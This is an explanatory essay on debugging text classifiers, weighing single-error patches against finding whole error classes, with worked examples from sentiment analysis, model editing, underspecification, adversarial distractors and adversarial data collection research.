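# Patching single model errors and finding whole classes of error

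## Errors, patches and error classes

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam. A sentiment classifier sorts text by the attitude it expresses, usually as positive, neutral or negative. Companies use sentiment classifiers on reviews, survey answers and social media posts. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, reported that one commercial sentiment classifier, Microsoft's Text Analytics, labelled the sentence "I am a racial minority" as negative. They found the error with a tool that uses a language model to propose test sentences. The sentence contains no complaint, and "neutral" would have been a reasonable label.

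Whoever maintains the classifier can correct the error on that one sentence, or they can look for the kind of sentence the classifier gets wrong for the same reason and try to correct all of those errors. The two jobs take different amounts of work and achieve different things. Where a classifier's answers come from helps explain why.

### How a classifier learns

Programmers usually build a text classifier from labeled examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect texts, have people label each one, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the program until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a small example with five film reviews, three negative and two positive. The algorithm, naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs in each category. To label a new review, it takes each category's share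 of the training reviews, multiplies it by the probability of each of the review's words in that category, and picks the category with the larger product. For "predictable with no fun", the products are 0.000061 for negative and 0.000032 for positive, so the algorithm correctly labels the review negative.

The model also learns a bad rule from the same five reviews. The word "no" occurs in them once, in a negative review ("no surprises and very few laughs"), so the model counts it towards negative wherever it appears. In a new review that reads "no dull moments", only "no" counts, because the algorithm ignores unknown words and neither "dull" nor "moments" occurs in the training reviews. The review scores 0.035 for negative and 0.014 for positive. This kind of rule is called a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the training examples without capturing what makes them right.

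Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, which consider word order and context and store what they learn in a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. They still learn from labelled examples and can still pick up shortcuts. Developers often continue training an already trained network on a smaller set of examples for their task, which is called fine-tuning. Some instead give a large language model written instructions.

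A model's accuracy depends heavily on what its training examples cover. According to Microsoft's *Transparency note for Sentiment Analysis*, the company trained its model on product and service reviews, and the model is less accurate on other kinds of text. The note gives the example "Shafali was a strong leader", which the model may not label positive because "strong" has no clear positive sense in reviews. People seldom state their race in such reviews, which may partly explain the error on "I am a racial minority", although nobody outside Microsoft can confirm this.

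### What an average hides

Developers test a classifier on held-out data, labelled texts they kept out of training. They usually report accuracy, the share of those texts it labels correctly. Because accuracy is an average over all the texts, the results on a small group barely change it.

A hypothetical classifier is 95% accurate on 10,000 held-out texts, but only 30% accurate on the 200 of them in which people describe a group they belong to.

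| | Texts | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 9,440 | 360 | 96.3% |
| All texts | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

The self-descriptions make up 2% of the texts and 28% of the errors. If the classifier were as accurate on them as on the other texts, overall accuracy would rise from 95% to 96.3%, and if it got every one of them wrong, overall accuracy would fall only to 94.4%. The problem is harder to see in a smaller test set. With 500 texts, about ten would be self-descriptions, and they would account for about seven of the 25 errors. Someone reading those 25 errors could easily miss that seven are of the same kind.

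*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports real cases of this, with performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients that the data did not mark as separate groups. The subsets tended to be rare, badly labelled or hard to tell apart by eye, or to involve a feature that merely correlated with the diagnosis. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme numerical example. If 100 tweets in a million are about a certain pie company, a classifier that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate and finds none of them.

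### Slices and error classes

The 200 self-descriptions form a slice, a subset of data whose members share a property, whether or not the model fails on it. Restaurant reviews are a slice, and so are texts under ten words. *Domino* (2022), a paper on finding slices automatically, adds that an expert in the field should be able to recognise the shared property.

An error class is a describable set of inputs on which a model fails much more often than usual, for a shared reason. The first part of that definition is easy to put in mathematical form. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires the average loss on the slice (a penalty for wrong predictions) to exceed the average loss on all the data by more than some chosen margin:

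E[loss | input in slice] > E[loss] + ε

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the self-descriptions have an average loss of 0.70, against 0.05 overall, so they meet the condition for any margin below 0.65. But this condition alone is too easy to meet, because any collection of the model's mistakes is a "slice" with a loss of 1. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random set of misclassified images has a high error rate but is probably not coherent. Researchers therefore also require the members to have something in common. Even then, the formal condition doesn't explain why the model fails, which a maintainer needs to know to fix more than the cases already seen.

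In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) classify errors by cause in programs that extract facts from medical records. They call an error systematic when every instance has the same cause, such as a medical term missing from the program's dictionary, so one fix resolves many failures. Random errors, such as those from novel misspellings or very rare contexts, have no single cause. Trying to eliminate them means adding special cases until performance drops elsewhere, so Patterson and colleagues advise measuring them and deciding whether the remaining error rate is tolerable. They put content that large language models sometimes invent in a third category, since it comes from neither a missing rule nor an odd input.

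A single error does not show which class of errors it belongs to. Text Analytics also gave negative labels to "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing", so the error on "I am a racial minority" looks systematic. The class might be statements about race, statements by people who belong to groups that often face hardship, or any personal statement that does not resemble a review. Only more tests can determine which it is. If the class is personal statements that do not resemble reviews, "I am a plumber" should be at risk as well. If it is statements about race, fixing those sentences would be enough.

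Some failures are easiest to see by comparing two inputs. One is paraphrase sensitivity, in which rewording an input without changing its meaning changes the model's prediction. Ribeiro and Lundberg's participants found that Text Analytics labelled "I really liked this place" as positive and "I really like this place" as neutral. The tense differs, but few readers would think the second writer liked the place less.

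An attribute swap replaces one mention of a group or personal attribute with another and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin describe a 2018 experiment in which Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested about 200 sentiment systems on pairs of sentences that differed only in a first name, such as Shaniqua and Stephanie. Most systems gave lower sentiment scores to the sentences with African American names. A lower score doesn't always change the predicted label, so studies of both kinds of change often also report a flip rate, which is the share of changed inputs on which the predicted label changes.

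### What a maintainer can do

Back to the single sentence. A maintainer who wants "I am a racial minority" to come out as neutral has at least five options.

1. Hard-code the answer. The maintainer stores the sentence with its correct label, and the system checks the store before it runs the model. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, describe this as a common workaround and object that it does not survive small changes in the input. "I am part of a racial minority" would go to the model as before.

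2. Add a keyword rule, say, that any text containing "racial minority" is neutral. This reaches further, sometimes too far, since "The manager insults every racial minority who works here" would become neutral too. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, use the word "bomb" to illustrate the difficulty. A rule that replaces it with "good" works for tacos and fails when the police find a bomb in the restaurant.

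3. Fine-tune on the sentence. This changes the model itself, and in most neural networks every prediction depends on all the parameters, so other answers can move. Sinitsin and colleagues measured this on an image classifier with a 6.3% error rate. When they used the simplest update method to force a new label, usually a wrong one, onto a single picture, the error rate on the whole test set shifted by 3.8 percentage points on average. The method that disturbed the same model least brought that down to 1.24.

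4. Fine-tune on many similar sentences. Murty and colleagues speak of collecting hundreds of examples, which is tedious, and warn that the model may still learn a shortcut. If most of the new examples use "bomb" as slang, the model may come to treat the word as praise everywhere.

5. Retrain from scratch on the original data plus new examples. Sinitsin and colleagues name this as the other common workaround, and their complaint is the computing cost.

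A patch is a change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to fix one or a few observed errors. Hard-coding is always a patch, and so is fine-tuning on the one sentence. A keyword rule usually is, though a maintainer can write one to cover a whole class. The last two options are patches if the maintainer chooses fifty rewordings of "I am a racial minority" as the new examples, but an attempt to fix a whole class if the fifty sentences cover race, illness, disability and immigration.

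Microsoft's customers have less choice. According to Azure's documentation, they cannot customise the model in the current version of the service, which Microsoft plans to retire on March 31, 2029. They can do little more than hard-code answers and add keyword rules in their own software.

### Three questions about a correction

The five film reviews are small enough to follow a correction all the way through. Suppose the maintainer adds "no dull moments" to the training set as a positive review and retrains. The model now labels that review as positive, so the observed error is gone. "No boring scenes" is praise of the same form, and it still comes out negative, because "boring" counts towards negative and nothing in the new example changed that. Meanwhile "no plot", a complaint that the old model labelled correctly, has become positive. "No" now occurs once in each category, and the balance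 tips very slightly the other way, 0.029 to 0.028. With so few training sentences each addition weighs far more than it would in practice, but a maintainer of a real system has to check for the same three things:

- Is the observed case fixed?
- Are unseen members of its error class fixed?
- Is everything else unharmed?

Research on model editing (making small, targeted changes to a trained model) has standard measures close to these. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, define them as reliability (the edited input now gets the desired output), generalizability (so do inputs with the same meaning) and locality (unrelated inputs keep their old outputs). *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) uses the same three under slightly different names. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) names two ways an edit can fail: undergeneralization,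 where it changes the edited case but not its equivalents, and overgeneralization, where it also changes inputs that look similar but mean something else.

The second and third questions are stricter than the corresponding measures, generalizability and locality. Generalizability covers rewordings of the edited input, and "I am hard of hearing" is not a rewording of "I am a racial minority", even if the model fails on both for the same reason. An edit could therefore score perfectly on generalizability and leave most of its error class uncorrected. Similarly, a locality test on unrelated inputs would not include "no plot", which went wrong because it resembles the corrected review. Pohl and colleagues also call the effect of edits on a model's overall abilities "a constant blind spot".

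The word "unseen" in the second question matters because, once a maintainer has fine-tuned on a sentence, a right answer on it is weak evidence about any other sentence. Patterson and colleagues warn that accuracy on new data will be much lower than accuracy on a test set that the developers used for tuning. The same applies to a list of known failures once the model has been trained on it.

People who work on classifiers disagree about whether to correct single errors or target whole classes of error. Some hold that correcting single errors leaves the class intact, so users keep meeting the same failure when the wording changes. The best reply is that corrections are quick and take little effort, and that enough of them together can make a difference, especially if they follow the errors users actually run into. Those who prefer to target classes disagree about how to find them. Some want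 developers to write down how the model should behave and test each point. Others doubt that anyone can think of all the right tests in advance, and prefer to search the model's errors for groups that belong together.

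## The view that correcting single errors leaves the class intact

A programmer can usually trace a conventional program's wrong answer to a line of code. If a payroll program underpays overtime because someone typed 1.4 instead of 1.5, changing that number corrects everyone's pay, even for people who never complained. A learned classifier such as Text Analytics has no such line to change. Whatever made it label "I am a racial minority" as negative is spread across its parameters.

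A maintainer therefore can't edit the rule directly. Fine-tuning on the sentence only gives the learning algorithm one more example to fit, and many different sets of parameter values will fit it. The argument against single corrections is that most of those sets get the corrected sentence right but still fail on similar ones.

Correcting the model's label for one sentence leaves open how it labels the rest of the error class. Suppose the class contains 20 other sentences, each of which the model could label positive, neutral or negative. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to label them, all compatible with the right answer on the corrected sentence, but only one is right for all 20. Training doesn't produce one of these labellings at random, so the count doesn't give the probability that the model will get the whole class right.

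### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named and measured this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which can have infinitely many solutions.

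One of their illustrations comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A forecaster can estimate the growth rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early counts, but the epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once under the first pair and about 4.5% under the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help a forecaster choose between them, but more case counts from the same weeks would not.

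The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, which gave them 100 models that differed only in their random seeds (the numbers that fix arbitrary choices such as the starting parameters). One task was to score how similar two sentences are. All the models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others. A model's accuracy on the task poorly predicted how strong this correlation was.

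Image classifiers varied in a similar way. Across 50 networks trained identically except for the random seed, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs.

Good held-out accuracy after a classifier is corrected is weak evidence that it now has the right rule. If the classifier is retrained from scratch and fails less often on the error class, the cause may be the new examples or the new random seed. D'Amour and colleagues warn that a result on this kind of test describes one trained model, not the method that produced it. To attribute the improvement to the new examples, the maintainer would have to retrain several times with them and several times without them.

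D'Amour and colleagues studied ordinary training, so applying their finding to patches is an inference. It seems a safe one, because if an entire training set leaves this much of a model's behavior undetermined, a few extra examples are unlikely to determine it.

Correcting errors is harder when the training data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, so it predicted cancer well in those pictures. A few corrected examples would be outnumbered by those in which the shortcut works.

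### Three ways a correction goes wrong

Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, describe what can happen when developers try to teach a model a principle by adding examples. One principle in the paper is that religion does not connote sentiment, which a developer might teach with neutral sentences containing religious words.

**Overfitting** means that the model learns the examples and little beyond them. Khani and Ribeiro illustrate this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on pairs like "All cats like tuna" and "All small cats like tuna", where the first implies the second, may recognise the pattern only when the second sentence adds an adjective. It may then miss that "all animals eat" implies "all cats eat".

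**A new shortcut.** The model picks one up from the added examples, such as "all sentences with religious terms are neutral".

Interference occurs when the correction damages behaviour in another area. A model that learned the shortcut about religious terms would label "I love Islam" as neutral. A model trained on the pairs about cats might predict that "Some cats like tuna" implies "Some small cats like tuna", which is false if only large cats do.

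Ribeiro and Lundberg found a shortcut of this kind while correcting errors on sentences about immigration. They fine-tuned a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, on test sentences that included "I am an undocumented new hire" and "I am for refugee immigration". Neither should be labeled negative, and after fine-tuning neither was. But the model now also often labeled strongly positive or negative sentences about immigration "neutral", including "I oppose the muslim ban", which Ribeiro and Lundberg count as negative. "Neutral" is wrong here because the writer plainly has an attitude, even if it's debatable whether opposing a ban is a negative sentiment.

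The fine-tuning could produce this because the immigration tests that Ribeiro and Lundberg print from before the correction all require that a sentence *not* be negative. A model that labels everything about immigration as neutral passes every one of them. The correction also covered much more than a single sentence, so a maintainer can make this mistake even when trying to fix a whole topic.

Ribeiro and Lundberg write that fixing a bug "often overcompensates" in the first rounds, so their procedure retests the model after each correction. In their example, the model handled both kinds of statement correctly after a second round that included "I am against all deportations" as a negative sentence. They also mention the opposite risk, that a model corrected on the subtopics its maintainers have found may still fail on a related one, with sentences such as "I have a work visa". They give no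 figure for how often this happens.

Khani and Ribeiro measured the effect of a shortcut using product reviews in which "battery life" appeared only in positive examples and "my skin" only in negative ones. Training on more reviews with the same bias raised accuracy on biased reviews from 86.7% to 98.6% but lowered accuracy on the full range of reviews with those phrases from 82.6% to 80.7%.

### A correction worked through in three equations

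Khani and Ribeiro also give an example small enough to solve by hand. Each input is a list of three numbers, x = [x₁, x₂, x₃], and the model multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃

The maintainer wants to correct the model on a group of inputs in which the first two numbers are always equal, and has one labelled example from that group: x = [1, 1, 0] should give 2. This requires

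θ₁ + θ₂ = 2.

Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the equation, including [2, 0, 0], [1, 1, 0] and [0, 2, 5]. Khani and Ribeiro assume that training picks the set with the smallest norm, which is the one with the smallest value of θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃². This assumption has some basis, since gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches this set in linear problems like this one if all the weights start at zero. The third weight should then be 0, because any other value increases the sum without helping to satisfy the equation. The sum of the other two squares is smallest when the first two weights are equal, so the weights are [1, 1, 0].

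This model predicts 0 for the input [0, 0, 1], which also belongs to the group because its first two numbers are equal. Suppose 0 is the right answer.

The real model also has to fit its older training data, here the single point x = [0, 1, 1], which should give 2, so there are now two equations.

θ₁ + θ₂ = 2
θ₂ + θ₃ = 2

Both θ₁ and θ₃ must equal 2 − θ₂, so the quantity to minimise is

2(2 − θ₂)² + θ₂².

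Its derivative is −4(2 − θ₂) + 2θ₂, or 6θ₂ − 8, which is zero at θ₂ = 4/3. The other two weights are therefore 2/3 each, giving [2/3, 4/3, 2/3]. The model fits the correction and the older point exactly, since 2/3 + 4/3 = 2 in both cases. But for [0, 0, 1], it now predicts 2/3 instead of 0.

More examples like the first one would not change the weights, however many the maintainer added. Labelling [2, 2, 0] as 4 gives 2θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 4, which is the old equation doubled. The maintainer needs an example from the group in which the third number varies. Labelling [0, 0, 1] as 0 gives a third independent equation, θ₃ = 0. Then θ₂ must be 2 and θ₁ must be 0, so the weights are [0, 2, 0].

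The same arithmetic gives the model's state before the correction, when it had only the older point, and its answers on [1, 0, 0], an input outside the group.

| Training points | Weights | [1, 1, 0] | [0, 1, 1] | [0, 0, 1] | [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older point only | [0, 1, 1] | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Older point and correction | [2/3, 4/3, 2/3] | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both, plus [0, 0, 1] → 0 | [0, 2, 0] | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

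If the last row is correct, the correction fixed the observed case and moved the unseen member of the group, [0, 0, 1], a third of the way towards the right answer. It also broke [1, 0, 0], which the old model got right. One more example, chosen because it varied in a way the first did not, fixed both cases.

Khani and Ribeiro prove an upper limit on how many such extra examples a correction can need. Roughly, the limit is the number of independent ways members of the group can vary that the correction left out and that the older data affect but don't settle. Here that number is one. The proof assumes a linear model, error-free labels, more weights than training points, and that the left-out variation has no effect on the answer. Nobody can list these kinds of variation for a large neural network, so the maintainer doesn't know how many examples are missing or where to look for them.

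### Early experiments

Two experiments from before 2019 did much to support this view, and in both, the researchers corrected their models with far more than a few examples.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. To the end of each paragraph they added a distractor sentence, which resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph gave the answer, John Elway, and the distractor mentioned a quarterback, Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A program answered "Jeff Dean". Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which measures how much the given answer overlaps with the right one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

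They then tried to remove the weakness by generating a distractor for every training example and training one of the models, BiDAF, from scratch on the original and altered examples together. To see what it had learned, they also wrote modified distractors that went at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean.

| F1 score on | Original training | With distractors in training |
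|---|---|---|
| Unaltered paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified distractor at the start | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The training recovered nearly all of the loss on the original kind of distractor and very little on the modified kind. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. The corrected examples were too much alike, just as [2, 2, 0] is too much like [1, 1, 0]. There was hardly a shortage of them, since the data set has more than 100,000 questions. A follow-up, *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), placed the distractors at random positions and varied the fake answers, so that ignoring the last sentence would no longer work.

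Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found a similar gap in image recognition. They trained networks to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. The distortions included salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

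Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one distortion beat human observers at recognising pictures with that distortion, but networks trained on one of two kinds of noise were close to guessing on the other. They then trained networks on all the distortions except one of the two kinds of noise. These networks did well on the eight distortions they were trained on but scored only 11 to 14% on the noise that was left out. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

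Both experiments used networks trained from scratch for one task. Developers now usually start from models already trained on far more varied data, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a current classifier would perform. The experiments still show that a network can be excellent on the corrected form of a problem and nearly useless on another form that people would barely tell apart from it.

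### The missing gorillas in Google Photos

A company can also make an error disappear without changing the model. In 2015 Google's new Photos app, which sorts pictures by what is in them, labelled photographs of the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported that Google was "appalled". Google executive Yonatan Zunger promised longer-term work on the recognition itself, including "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", as RTÉ quoted him.

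Google immediately stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, and the block was still in place eight years later. For The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), reporters searched a collection of 44 images and found that the app recognised most animals but returned nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons, orangutans or monkeys, although all were pictured in the collection. Apple's app behaved in much the same way. Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the original error occurred because the training data had too few photographs of Black people.

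Blocking the label patched the system around the model. The app could no longer call anyone a gorilla, but the patch did nothing about whatever led the model to confuse Black people with animals. It also stopped users from searching for several kinds of primate. Google said it had improved its technology and diversified its image collections, but with the label blocked, users could not check whether the confusion was gone.

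The decision has a reasonable defence. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because few people need to search for gorillas and repeating the error would do serious harm. A Google spokesman gave the same reason in 2023. If a company can't quickly correct a whole class of errors, hiding the worst one may be its best immediate option.

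Blocking certain labels cannot prevent the same confusion under another label. The New York Times also reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that years later Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that Google corrected this before release. *Dear Apple Photos* (PetaPixel, 2025) describes how Apple's app confused the writer's late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana, with his wife's late dog. A photo app cannot easily do without the label "dog". These are separate products and the second case is one family's experience, so neither shows that Google's original error survived. They do show why blocking labels is a poor substitute for finding out which people a model misidentifies.

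### How far the argument goes

The argument's weak point is that it relies on what most functions do. Most of the functions that fit a correction may well fail on the rest of the class, but a learning algorithm is more likely to find some functions than others, and it may find a good one. In the linear example, the correction reduced the error on an input the maintainer had never labelled. Jia and Liang's model made a small gain of about five points on the modified distractors. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on one distortion slightly improved performance on other distortions in a few cases, but reduced it in others.

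Even five thousand examples chosen to cover an entire error class are compatible with many functions, as Jia and Liang's much larger set was. The examples need to distinguish the intended rule from the alternatives, and a single well-chosen sentence may do that better than a thousand that resemble each other. In the immigration case, a few clearly negative sentences among the neutral ones would have counted against the rule that everything about immigration is neutral.

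D'Amour and colleagues are fairly hopeful. They conclude that if several models are equally accurate and only some behave well, developers can add requirements that select the good ones without losing accuracy.

Underspecification therefore shows that a patch need not generalise, and it suggests that the patches most at risk are those whose examples share both a surface feature and a label. It does not show that patches never generalise. To find out how often they fail to, researchers have to correct real models and test them on members of the class that were left out of the correction.

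## The view that enough corrections add up

A patch can be worth making even if it leaves most of its error class untouched. People who defend fixing errors as they are observed argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways a model will go wrong, whereas an error that a user reports has mattered to somebody. A team that invents its own tests may spend a week on sentences no customer would type. Working through user complaints avoids this, and if one sentence causes half of the complaints, correcting that sentence alone halves them.

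Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, want to be able to "repair a model on demand" because failures are hard to anticipate. They compare this to medical treatment, which should cure the complaint and leave the healthy parts alone. They want to avoid retraining from scratch because the new model may differ drastically from the old one and lose properties its maintainers wanted to keep. The worry is fair, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models vary considerably with the random seed alone. To find the cause of the failures in the training data, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues update the model on the collected failures and identify the training examples whose labels it now predicts less well. They then erase the influence of those examples, which conflict with the right answers.

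Some errors, like the one in Google Photos, also need to be fixed before a thorough correction is ready. Malon, Li and Kruus (2022) point out in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites* that collecting hundreds or thousands of examples for every kind of error is slow, expensive and not always feasible. A correction that takes ten examples and half a minute is therefore appealing.

These are reasons to correct single errors even if each correction fixes only that error. The more ambitious claim is that a modest number of corrected examples often fixes many more cases than the examples themselves.

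### Inoculation with a hundred examples

Some of the best early evidence came from research on a different question. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) asked why models fail on challenge sets, which are test sets built to expose a particular weakness. A model might fail because it cannot handle such inputs, or only because its training data contained none. To find out which, they fine-tuned models on a small number of examples from each challenge set, a method they called inoculation.

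They first trained a model on ordinary data and measured it on both an ordinary test set and the challenge set. Then they fine-tuned it on a few challenge examples, stopping once its accuracy on separate ordinary data had gone five passes without improving, and measured it again on both test sets. They distinguished three outcomes:

- The model catches up on the challenge set and keeps its ordinary accuracy. The original training data probably lacked variety.
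- Neither score changes much. The weakness probably lies in the model itself.
- Ordinary accuracy falls, whether or not the challenge score improves. Something in the challenge examples conflicts with the ordinary ones.

Five of the six challenge sets were for natural language inference, and the sixth was Jia and Liang's set of paragraphs with distractor sentences. Liu and colleagues tested two models on each set and saw similar trends in both models. The table gives the results for one of them.

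| Challenge set | What is unusual about it | Gap closed by fine-tuning | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Over 90%, with 100 examples | Kept |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Over 90%, with 100 examples | Kept |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little | Kept |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little | Kept |
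| Numerical reasoning | Quantities to compare | All, with 100 examples | Fell substantially |
| Distractor sentences | An irrelevant sentence that resembles the question | Over 60%, with 400 examples | Fell by 7% |

Defenders of small corrections hope for results like those on word overlap and negation. The hundred examples, less than 0.03% of the original training data, removed nearly all of a large weakness with no visible side effects. But success on a challenge set may mean that the model has learned the quirks of that set rather than the ability it was meant to test, as Liu and colleagues suspect happened with numerical reasoning.

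The distractor result also suggests that some of the damage may come from training on corrections without ordinary examples. When Jia and Liang retrained the same model on ordinary and distractor examples together, it lost less than one point on unaltered paragraphs. Fine-tuning on distractor examples alone lowered its score much more.

### Ten examples, and twenty to protect the rest

Malon and colleagues turned this into a repair method. They used 13 test suites, each a group of similar sentences on which a BERT model did badly. For each suite in turn, they corrected the model on ten examples and kept the rest for testing. One suite concerned clauses that follow an "if". For example, "If the judge slept, the actor left" does not imply that the actor left.

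The simplest method was to fine-tune on the ten examples until the model got them all right, which never took more than three passes. On the five natural language inference suites, this raised average accuracy on the unseen sentences from under 1% to 99%. It also lowered average accuracy on the original test data from 83.8% to 81.2%, a serious loss for a model that mostly handles ordinary inputs.

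To limit that loss, they added three steps:

1. After the fine-tuning, run the corrected model on randomly chosen examples from the original training data, until it has newly failed on 20 that the old model got right.
2. Discard the corrected model and go back to the old one.
3. Fine-tune the old model on the ten corrections and the 20 endangered examples together, until it gets all 30 right.

Reusing old training examples to preserve what a model already knows is called replay. The 20 examples here are unusually informative because the correction has just caused the model to get them wrong. In the linear example, they correspond to the equations that the correction would otherwise violate. With this method, average accuracy on the original inference data was 83.7%, almost the same as before the correction, and accuracy on the unseen sentences was 97%.

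The whole procedure took 25 seconds on one suite. Retraining on all the original data with the ten new examples mixed in took three and a half hours and worked far worse, averaging only 40% on the unseen sentences from the five inference suites. Ten examples among hundreds of thousands were too few to have much effect. Retraining did work when Malon and colleagues repeated the ten examples until they made up half of every batch, but they estimated this would take about seven hours.

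The method also clearly failed on a sentiment suite about whose opinion counts, where it raised accuracy on the unseen sentences from 62% to 78% but lowered accuracy on the original data from 92.5% to 88.5%. Five examples were too few for reliable results. Malon and colleagues acknowledge that their suites came from templates, which makes the sentences in each suite very similar and easier to learn, and they call for suites built without templates.

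A further condition is that somebody had already sorted the failures, so the ten examples all belonged to the same suite. A maintainer collecting user complaints has no such labels. The maintainer would have to recognise "I am a racial minority" and "I am hard of hearing" as members of the same class before using them as two of the ten. Malon and colleagues suggest organising existing errors by hand, which is already a small amount of error-class discovery.

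### Corrections in rounds

Another approach skips the sorting and relies on repetition. People look for inputs the model gets wrong, its developers train it on those inputs, and people then search the improved model for more. Researchers call this adversarial data collection because the people are trying to make the model fail. The inputs are ordinary sentences that other people can label correctly.

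Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) give the reasoning behind this view in *Adversarial NLI*. If a model relies on a shortcut, people will be able to fool it, and each success provides a training example that counts against the shortcut, until the shortcut no longer works. Nobody has to describe the error class, as long as it keeps producing errors to train on.

In their study, paid writers were each shown a short passage and a target label, and had to write a sentence that related to the passage as the label described but that the model would mislabel. Other people then checked the sentences the model had mislabeled. The researchers ran three rounds and collected about 163,000 training examples. In the first round, 18.3% of the writers' attempts produced confirmed model errors. The rate fell to 8.1% in the second round and was 8.6% in the third, which used a wider range of texts. On Wikipedia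 passages alone, the third-round rate was 6.9%.

Part of that fall happened because the researchers replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round. Following BERT through all three test sets is a fairer way to see what the corrections did. Random guessing would score 33%, and BERT's initial score on the first set is zero because that set contains only sentences that had fooled it.

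| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Adding the second round's data raised the score on that round's test by 12.6 points, and adding the third round's data raised the score on the third test by about as much. The corrections also helped with errors from rounds that were still to come, but never by more than about four points.

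The corrections also helped on some independently written tests. Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa on the collection of challenge sets that Liu and colleagues had drawn from. Adding the three rounds of examples to its training data raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its scores on negation and word overlap barely changed. Its accuracy on ordinary test data didn't fall.

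Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the procedure into a public platform with four initial tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. They hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which people must find harder errors as models improve, and those errors are then used to train better models. They defend the search for failures by arguing that the worst case matters more than the average once a system deals with people.

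One of the original arguments for working from failures was that they show the errors users actually encounter. That argument is weaker when people are paid to fool a model, because they may write sentences that no user would. Kiela and colleagues partly addressed this in their sentiment task by giving some workers a sentence from a real review to edit. The edited sentences were more varied than those workers wrote from scratch.

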